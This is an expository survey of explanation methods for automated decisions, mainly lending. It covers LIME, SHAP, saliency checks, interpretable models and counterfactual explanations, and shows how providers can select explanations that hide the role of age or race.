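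Even full access to a model may not show which explanation of its inner workings is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search for such explanations in small neural networks, with every internal value open to inspection. Many different sets of components reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and each set had several valid interpretations. These incompatible explanations all passed strict tests in which researchers intervene on the network's parts. Developers can still find out what their model would decide about a given applicant, which is usually enough for someone who wants to know whether her age made the difference.

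In their interview with Kayser-Bril, Le Merrer and Trédan compared checking an online system to inspecting a restaurant. Inspectors can't judge a restaurant's hygiene from the dishes it serves, so they go into the kitchen and measure the fridge's temperature. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to check some things from outside, using a cryptographic proof that the provider computed the explanation correctly and from the same model that made the decision, without revealing the model. This would stop a provider from using one rule and explaining another, but a correctly computed explanation can still leave out the applicant's age.

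The assumption about general rules fits some explanations better than others. Dasgupta and colleagues find that a path through a decision tree, or a highlighted passage of text, makes clear which other cases it covers, but a feature attribution often doesn't. For example, a large negative score beside one applicant's savings doesn't show which other applicants' savings would count just as heavily. A counterfactual explanation commits the provider to even less, since it gives the decision for only one changed input.

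Dropping the assumption would not help the recipient, because a weaker explanation gives her less to check. Le Merrer and Trédan chose the demanding reading to constrain the provider as much as they could. If a provider can hide a feature even when its explanations have to look like general rules, it can do so more easily with vague or incomplete ones. Dasgupta and colleagues show that if every explanation covers only its own case, nobody can verify explanations from the outside. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) reach a similar conclusion about explanations that cover very small groups of similar cases, and say that auditors will need fuller access to the model.

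### Facebook's advertisement explanations

Finding out what an explanation leaves out requires knowing the real basis of the decision. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues obtained this knowledge by buying Facebook advertisements themselves. Facebook had recently added a "Why am I seeing this?" button to its advertisements. The researchers first used a browser extension to collect 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 volunteers. No explanation gave more than one characteristic as a definite reason for the advertiser's choice of audience. This looked suspicious because advertisers could combine many characteristics, but most might have used only one.

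They then ran 135 campaigns of their own, aimed at the volunteers. Of these, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations from 14 people. In 79 campaigns they had selected people by two or three characteristics, but each explanation named only one.

When the researchers combined two characteristics of the same type, such as an interest in video games and an interest in photography, Facebook always named the one that more of its users had in its explanation. This is nearly the least informative choice, because a common characteristic does little to explain why an advertiser picked one person over another. The researchers tested this in only 23 campaigns, and the news site Quartz rightly reported the pattern as suggestive, not proved.

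Some explanations also included a reason that had played no part in the advertiser's choice. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation included the statement that the advertiser might want to reach people where the volunteer was. Because of the word "might", the statement was not strictly false, so Andreou and colleagues classed it as misleading. They did not believe Facebook had misled people on purpose, and were more worried that dishonest advertisers could exploit the gaps.

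Le Merrer and Trédan cite the study as a real case and describe their own result as a formal proof of why people cannot trust Facebook's explanations. The study itself supports the milder claim that the explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading. The proof shows that a user with one advertisement and one explanation could not have told whether the explanation was complete, careless or deceitful.

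Facebook has since stopped letting advertisers select people by data bought from outside brokers. Its explanations had mentioned this practice without saying which data the advertiser used. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, added a section to the explanations on the user's own activity. Castleman and Korolova (2024) then collected 3,868 ads from 201 participants for *Why am I Still Seeing This*. Among the ads for local goods and services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States.

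Castleman and Korolova suspect that the cause is Meta's move to AI systems that find an audience without detailed instructions from the advertiser. They couldn't confirm this because they had not placed the advertisements and did not know what the advertisers had chosen. If they are right, an advertiser may have asked only for adults in the United States. The explanation would then describe that request accurately but leave out how Meta's system picked the person who saw the advertisement.

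## How accurate are explanation methods when the provider is honest?

An honest lender still has to find out how its model reached a decision. An employee can read a two-line rule, but if the model is a neural network or several hundred decision trees, the lender needs another program to work out which features mattered, and that program can be wrong. The best-known of these programs, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions for any model they can run on inputs they generate.

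### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in question. For a refused applicant it would work like this:

1. Invent several thousand applicants by varying her details at random.
2. Run the lender's model on each of them and record the output.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight, which is smaller the less they resemble her.
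4. Fit a linear model (a weighted sum of a few features) to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted applicants count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If *f* is the lender's model, *g* the linear stand-in, *x* the real applicant and *z* an invented one, LIME looks for the *g* with the smallest value of

> Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

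*D* measures how different two applicants are, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

The choice of distance can change which features appear to matter. Rule A from the earlier example approves people with an income of at least 30,000 if they have savings of at least 20,000 or are under 60. The applicant is 62, with an income of 32,000 and savings of 12,000. Suppose LIME gives real weight only to invented applicants within a year of her age and within 1,000 of her income and savings. The rule refuses all of them, so every feature gets a score of zero. If their ages vary by five years instead, some are under 60 and get the loan, so age gets a nonzero score but savings still get zero. Savings get a nonzero score only when some of the invented applicants have at least 20,000. An applicant who saw one of these explanations wouldn't know what distance LIME had used.

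Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They also tested LIME on models that classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME found over 90% of the words that mattered. That is a good result, but those models were simple enough to read without LIME, and the test checked only whether LIME found the right words, not whether it scored them correctly.

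LIME generates synthetic applicants at random, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, still lists this instability among LIME's known faults. Using more samples reduces the instability but does not address the choice of distance.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which gives each of an applicant's features a share of the difference between the model's output for her and its average output. SHAP sets these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

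For *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

With two features there are only two orders. Among applicants with enough income, only savings and age matter under Rule A. If half of these applicants have savings below 20,000, one in five is 60 or older, and savings and age are unrelated, the rule refuses 10% of them. With an approval counted as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average output is 0.9. For someone known only to have low savings, the expected output is 0.8, because four in five such people are under 60. For someone known only to be 60 or older, it is 0.5. For the applicant, who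 has low savings and is 62, it is 0.

| Order | Change due to savings | Change due to age |
|---|---|---|
| Savings first | 0.9 to 0.8, or −0.1 | 0.8 to 0, or −0.8 |
| Age first | 0.5 to 0, or −0.5 | 0.9 to 0.5, or −0.4 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The scores add up to −0.9, the whole difference between the applicant and the average. The lender's notice mentioned only her savings, but SHAP gives her age a score twice as large, so a lender who ran this calculation in good faith would learn something important about its own rule.

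They would not learn it if they compared her only with other applicants aged 60 or older. Half of that group gets the loan and knowing her age changes nothing, so SHAP assigns −0.5 to savings and 0 to age. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so an attribution means little unless the provider also names the comparison group.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof determines how to divide the total once *v* is fixed, but someone still has to define *v* by deciding what the model's output is when some features are unknown.

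### Correlated features and impossible applicants

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other people. To make the calculation manageable, Lundberg and Lee allow the assumption that features are independent, so the values can come from anyone in the data. This can produce a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in her current job. LIME can also create such unrealistic people. The training data included no one like them, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the feature scores in a real applicant's explanation.

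SHAP's exact definition avoids this by drawing only on people who share the features already known, but that causes a different problem when features are correlated. Rule B requires savings of 20,000 and ignores age. Suppose half of all applicants have that much, but 90% of those aged 60 or older do. For a 62-year-old applicant with low savings, learning her age first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. If her savings are already known, learning her age changes nothing. SHAP averages these two effects, +0.4 and 0, so the explanation would show that her age helped her by +0.2, even though the rule doesn't use age.

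The independence assumption gives the right answer here, a score of zero for age. Both versions of the score are meaningful. The one that assumes independence describes what the rule uses, and the other describes what an observer could infer from each fact. An applicant who wants to know whether the lender held her age against her needs the first, but a bar chart of scores doesn't show which version was used.

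SHAP scores also depend on how the lender represents features, such as whether it uses exact ages or groups them into bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes this sensitivity as established.

### How often the methods disagree

To find out how much these choices matter in practice, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

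The researchers then compared six methods on models trained with four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes. One model was a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for a number of defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of loan applications with twenty features, and worse still on news articles, where each word was a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same positions. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

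Some of this disagreement involves no error. In a linear model with output Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*, the gradient for income is its coefficient *w*, while SHAP, with independent features, gives *w* times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. An applicant with average income therefore gets a SHAP score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. Both numbers are exact, but the gradient measures the effect of a small rise in income, while the SHAP score measures the effect of the applicant's income differing from the average. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split among the gradient methods, which formed two pairs, with agreement within each pair but not between them.

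This defence works only if people know what each method measures, and many don't seem to. In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME or SHAP is the usual choice for tabular data (23%). People who go by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, but plausibility is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to decide, and only 14% suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate.

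*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often about how those models make decisions. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but the methods can agree and still be wrong, especially if they rely on the same kind of hypothetical applicants who could not exist.

### Explanations that ignored the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simple experiment to show that some explanation methods hardly described the model. They studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change.

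Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same highlighting no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. The highlighting from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change. In a second test, the researchers trained a network to memorise pictures with shuffled labels, so it could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

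The failing methods produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people would probably not notice anything wrong. Some other methods were harder to judge because their highlighting kept the bird's shape after scrambling, but the pluses and minuses attached to its parts were unrelated to the original ones.

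Later results have been more favorable to some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, as did plain gradients. The earlier pictures may have been so simple that a good explanation looked like an outline. The 2021 paper does not dispute the principle behind the test, and researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model, so a method that reversed every score would also pass.

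### Judging an explanation when nobody knows the right answer

A better test would compare each explanation with the correct one, but for most real models nobody knows the correct one. The usual substitute is to change the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this is circular. If a test scores explanations by how well they predict the model's output at invented points near the case, a method designed to minimise that prediction error will come first by definition. With squared error and normally distributed noise, that method is LIME.

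Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures of explanation quality, according to a review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. A survey cited in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) covered 381 papers on explainable AI, and only 5% of them explicitly set out to evaluate the methods in depth.

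Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built artificial data in which they could change one component at a time without creating impossible cases. For tables, they defined a feature's true importance as the change in the model's output when that feature drops by one small step. They tested nine methods on images, time series and tables and found significant limitations. Their standard is clear, but it favours one meaning of importance. SHAP compares a person with the average, so it can score badly on this test because it measures something else.

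Rawal and colleagues test explanations against real cases instead of invented ones. Their measure, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the person in question. When they applied it to four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each score came from five similar patients, so the difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is one patient.

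A provider can also deliberately make attribution methods mislead, and Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes them unsuitable where provider and recipient have opposed interests. Rawal and colleagues therefore also tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but were built to hide this from LIME or SHAP. AXE ranked the true explanation higher for all ten models, while one older measure did so for seven and another for three.

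AXE also has a weakness, because a feature can predict decisions without affecting them. In the example with Rule B, 90% of applicants aged 60 or older have enough savings. An explanation that attributed a 65-year-old's approval to her age would score about 0.9, even though the rule ignores age.

No measure yet guarantees that an explanation method will be accurate for every lender, and using an accurate model doesn't guarantee it either. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a simpler method on 32 datasets. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of its features, so a lender would have to test a method on its own data.

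### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Rudin thinks lenders and courts should avoid this problem by using models simple enough to read.

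Rudin adds that even a stand-in that predicts the model's decisions well may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same problem arose when age received +0.2 under a rule that ignores age.

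Her argument is strong against stand-ins meant to describe a whole model, but weaker against explanations with a narrower scope. "The lender would have approved you at 59" is exactly true under Rule A and much shorter than most models, because a true statement about one case doesn't have to reproduce the rule. LIME is meant to be accurate only near the case, although what counts as "near" depends on the choice of distance, which can matter a good deal.

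Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or number of past convictions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. In her own project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm would have.

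Krishna and colleagues trained models that provide a small independent check. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, reproduced COMPAS's risk categories with 84% accuracy, compared with 82% to 84% for three more complex models. On the loan applications, it reached 74%, and the complex models reached 69% to 75%. That test included only 200 applicants, so the best model classified just two more correctly than logistic regression did.

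Larger comparisons are less favourable to simpler models. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a decade of credit-scoring studies has found that combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A lender that makes 500,000 decisions a year would make 5,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it gave up. Some of those mistakes would be refusing people who would have repaid, so a less accurate model harms applicants as well as the lender. The loss of accuracy is greater for photographs and free text, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains, though she thinks researchers can make those models partly readable too.

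Even a readable model can be too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that nobody can take in a linear model with hundreds of important features, even if every coefficient is shown. Rudin herself favours models with only a few elements, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Nearly fifty researchers take a position close to hers in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They recommend that experts check a system's outputs against real outcomes and that developers build more readable models, instead of explaining opaque ones to win users' trust. They still consider explanation tools useful for debugging.

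For lending, the evidence favours trying a readable model first and asking the lender to show how much accuracy a more complex one would add. Rudin doubts that the market will encourage this, since a company that sells predictions could lose its profits if customers could copy the rule. A readable model also helps only the people who can see it. Rule A is very easy to read, but the applicant's notice still left out her age.

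## What does a counterfactual explanation establish, and what does it leave out?

Counterfactual explanations, such as "the lender would have approved you at 59", avoid much of the trouble with feature attributions. According to Huang and Grote, they have become the standard way in machine learning to help people understand a decision about them and change the next one. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the provider chooses which ones the applicant sees.

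### How the method works

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues proposed it, changes one or more of a person's features and keeps the others the same. Ideally, it gives the smallest change that would have led to the desired score.

A program finds such a change by searching through invented applicants. Let *x* be the real applicant, *x*′ an invented one, *f* the model and *y*′ the output that the real applicant wants. The program looks for the *x*′ that solves

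> min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The squared term is zero when the invented applicant gets exactly the desired output. The function *d* measures how much she differs from the real applicant, and λ sets how much an error in the output counts relative to that difference. The program starts from a random *x*′, improves it step by step, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to *y*′. This search is similar to training a model, except that it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the invented applicant. Running it from different starting points can produce several counterfactuals.

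The result depends on how *d* compares a year of age with a pound of savings. Wachter and colleagues suggest

> *d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over all features *k*. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of a feature's typical spread. To calculate it for savings, a lender finds the median amount, works out how far each person's savings are from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change then counts as small if it is small compared with how much people usually differ. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also favours changes to only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

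Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With unscaled squared differences, the search produced impossible students, including one with a grade average of −1.6. The scaled distance left earlier grades unchanged and gave usable answers. For example, the network would have predicted an average grade for one student if that student's exam score had been 34.

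Researchers had already used nearly the same search to fool image classifiers, by finding barely visible changes to a picture that make the classifier label it differently. Wachter and colleagues take this as a warning that a counterfactual should describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original.

### A claim that one query can test

Counterfactuals are especially useful for verification because they are definite claims. An auditor can test "you would have received the loan with savings of 20,000" without seeing inside the model, by entering the applicant's file with only the savings figure changed. If the system still refuses the loan, the statement is false. A provider could defend a disputed LIME or SHAP score by pointing to its choice of distance measure or comparison group, but it can't defend a false counterfactual that way.

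The applicant usually can't run this test herself, because by the time she saves the money and applies again, her other details or the model may have changed.

A successful test also establishes very little beyond the statement. Both lending rules compared earlier, the one that uses age and the one that doesn't, would pass it. Checking that the stated change is the *smallest* one that would have worked is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller change, including changes to several features at once. This is easy for a rule with three features, but nobody can try every combination with several hundred.

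### Two true counterfactuals for one refusal

The 62-year-old applicant with savings of 12,000 would have received the loan if she had either had savings of 20,000 or been 59. Suppose the typical spread among the lender's customers is 10,000 for savings and 10 years for age.

| Change | Size of change | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 20,000 instead of 12,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0.8 |
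| Age 59 instead of 62 | 3 years | 10 years | 0.3 |

Age is nearer, so a lender that followed the original method would tell her about her age, which the notice left out. But this depends on the lender's other customers. If their savings had a typical spread of more than about 26,700, the change in savings would have a distance below 0.3, and the same program would report savings instead, even though the applicant and the rule were the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls such scaling somewhat arbitrary. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income under one lender's data and $10,000 under a competitor's, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant.

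The lender would probably not mention her age in any case. Explanations meant as advice normally include only changes that a person can make, and she cannot become three years younger. Once the lender excludes age, the nearest remaining counterfactual is savings of 20,000. That explanation is true, passes the auditor's test and gives reasonable advice, but it omits the role of her age, which is the ground on which she could object.

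The same rule would remove most other protected features. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen for being easy to act on can hide a decision's reliance on race and lead people to believe they controlled the outcome.

Counterfactual explanations differ from the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give. To find those reasons, the official commentary on the credit rules suggests identifying the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. A counterfactual instead gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, so it may leave out a factor that counted heavily against the applicant. The US rules also forbid lenders to omit a principal reason. A lender that sent only counterfactuals people could act on might therefore break the rules without making a false statement.

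A counterfactual explanation may not reveal a protected feature's influence, even if the provider excludes nothing. In the law school example, the explanations for the two black students included a change of race: each would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam, though the same network assessed all five students. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of single decisions at finding systematic bias.

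### Selective choice

A provider with several true counterfactuals can pick the one that suits it best. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define this practice exactly in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Suppose a provider has decided which models and search methods it will use and how it will rank the results, for instance by how few features they change. Running every method on one case gives a set of candidate explanations. The provider is cherry-picking if it reports any candidate other than the top-ranked one.

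In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. It would have approved the loan if she were a man with an income of €28,000, which changes two features, or if she were 31 with an income of €26,000 and a permanent job, which changes three. A lender that prefers explanations with fewer changes should report the first, which mentions her sex, and is cherry-picking if it reports the second instead.

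But the lender can look at the candidates first and then announce a different ranking. If it scales income and age by their range among these cases, counts a switch of sex or job type as 1, and ranks by straight-line distance, the explanation that leaves out her sex comes first, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Distance is a respectable criterion, so an auditor who hears of it afterwards has no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the provider withholds part of the procedure it used.

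An auditor's chances of detecting cherry-picking depend on access. With full access, the auditor gets the provider's stated code, model, ranking and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The auditor can then rerun the stated procedure, but cannot see what else the provider tried. With partial access, the auditor has to estimate whatever is missing, such as the model or the seeds. An auditor who has only the explanations, like a group of refused applicants comparing letters, can hardly ever detect cherry-picking. An exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model, because the explanations may describe a pattern too complicated for that model to produce.

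Hinns and colleagues tested the case of full access on Adult, a standard set of census records. Their hypothetical provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who checked ten cases could see that some explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases, because no alternative changed fewer features. Among the first 100 cases, however, 8 had an alternative with fewer changes. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten randomly chosen cases would find no discrepancy about 43% of the time, and would have to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

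Measures of explanation quality did not reliably reveal the selection either. The researchers compared a search program that could change any feature with the same program when it could not change the sensitive ones. They ran 100 such pairs with different random seeds, and each run explained the same 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the restricted program changed fewer features on average, so its explanations scored better on sparsity, a common measure of quality. This can happen because the program tries random changes to one feature, then to two, and so on, and stops at the first success, so removing some features can prevent pointless changes. In the other 75 pairs, the restricted program scored the same or worse, but an auditor who saw only one run could not tell whether a worse score came from the restriction or from chance.

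These results come from search programs whose output depends heavily on chance. A lender with a simple rule could list every smallest change that would alter the decision, which would leave less room for selection. Selective explanations are mainly a danger to people who have no other information about the model. An auditor who can query the model can ignore the explanations and test whether changing an applicant's sex changes the decision.

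Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the ranking, the search method and the choice of seeds for each field in advance. That would stop a lender from picking its ranking after seeing the candidate explanations. These rules would not help the 62-year-old applicant if they told lenders to offer only changes that people can make. Her lender would report the top-ranked explanation every time, so it would not be cherry-picking by this definition, but she would still not learn that her age affected the decision.

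### Advice for next time and grounds for complaint

A rejected loan applicant may want the lender to give her both a way to get the loan in future and a reason to challenge the refusal. Huang and Grote set a moderate standard for information used to contest a decision. It must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. "You would have received the loan if you had been 59" meets that standard where the law protects older applicants, while "you would have received it with savings of 20,000" does not.

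Huang and Grote argue that a person may rely on any true counterfactual, whether or not it describes the smallest change. They imagine that a company rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white, but the company's measure of similarity counts that as a larger change. They think he should still be able to complain that his race made a difference, since they doubt that any such measure should decide which complaints he can make. For the same reason, they reject a proposal by Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh that providers should give whichever explanation best shows why they made the decision. Kenji has a complaint if a different race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for it.

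A thorough check for discrimination needs many counterfactuals. A company might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have interviewed as a white man. Changing one feature at a time would miss this. With five protected features that have only two values each, there are 31 combinations of changes to test.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The counterfactual was that he would have got an interview with a better test result. His case also had to establish that his illness had lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Someone with the same counterfactual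 but no such reports might have been unable to contest the decision.

Some decisions are wrong because a generally sound pattern does not fit one person. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have put him at lower risk if he were not vegan. That pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is 95% accurate, the counterfactual helps him argue that he is among the 5% it gets wrong. He can make this argument only because he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related, and because the hospital happened to give him that counterfactual and not another.

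Huang and Grote are less hopeful than Wachter and colleagues that counterfactuals will help people find errors in their data. Under EU law, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but providers need not tell them which records influenced a decision. Someone might have to look through tens of thousands of items, and Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual shows her where to look. Huang and Grote reply with the case of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain value would have been enough, she can work out that hers is already below it. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may start saving for one even though she already qualifies for the loan.

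Huang and Grote would have the bank show Aisha her record and ask her whether it is correct. For a mortgage file with a few dozen entries, this is clearly better than a counterfactual, because she can find any mistake regardless of which explanation the bank chooses. For a company that holds thousands of items about each person, a counterfactual could still help her decide what to check first. To make complaints easier in general, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects put a limited number of their own queries to the system, with a case worker's help.

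### Acting on the advice

Counterfactuals can also disappoint people who only want advice. A counterfactual changes one or two features and keeps the rest fixed, which is rarely possible in life. Suppose the applicant takes three years to save another 8,000 and retires at 65 on a pension of 25,000. She has the savings she was told about, but her income has fallen below the required 30,000, so the lender refuses her again. The notice didn't mention income because hers was high enough at the time.

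Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with income and length of employment. Someone told he needs a higher income might change jobs, but this resets his length of employment to zero, so he may be refused the loan. If he waits for a pay rise instead, his length of employment also grows, so he may need a smaller rise than the one stated. Neither option matches the instruction "increase your income and keep everything else the same".

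Huang and Grote report a more general version of this objection by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who point out that people can learn from a counterfactual what would have to be different, but not how to bring it about. Karimi and colleagues want providers to model how features affect one another, such as how income affects savings, and then recommend the least demanding action whose combined effects would change the decision.

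Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out such causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also point out that causal links don't matter when someone is looking for a mistake in her data, because a wrong entry for income does not make the entry for savings wrong. The objection is therefore strong against counterfactuals used as advice but weak against their use for verification. Whether the lender would have approved the same file with a different age depends on its model, not on how people come to have savings.

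Advice can also fail when improving on some measure does not always raise an applicant's chances. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant who follows the advice to stay longer could stay past the favoured range. Lenders also set interest rates, so "you would have received the loan" may refer only to an expensive loan. A lender could choose the rate most profitable for itself and explain how to qualify for a loan at that rate.

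Even a well-meaning lender does not know which changes are easy for an applicant. One person can find a better job within a month, while another cannot because they are caring for a parent. To give each suitable advice, the lender would have to learn much more about their lives. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since advice meant to give people more control would require them to give up some privacy.

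Finally, the lender may have replaced its model by the time an applicant returns, since lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kinjo (2025) adds that the advice can depend on an arbitrary choice between models. An applicant might need to earn £5,000 more under one model and £15,000 more under another that is equally accurate. Kinjo's method searches for changes that do well under several models at once. It presents a change only if every alternative that does better under one model does worse under another. Kinjo tested it on web search trends and on data about an educational programme, so it is not yet clear how well it would work for loans.

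Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract in which the lender promises to approve an applicant who makes the stated change within a set period. The lender, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk of a new model. The lender would also have to approve people whom its newer model rates as unlikely to repay, so lenders would probably agree only to short periods, which might not help someone who needs three years to save the money.

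### Explanation Cards

Another response is to tell people how far they can rely on a counterfactual. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers send this information with each explanation. In their opening example, a bank advises a refused applicant, aged 32, to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She is likely to assume that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complicated model, all three assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is true.

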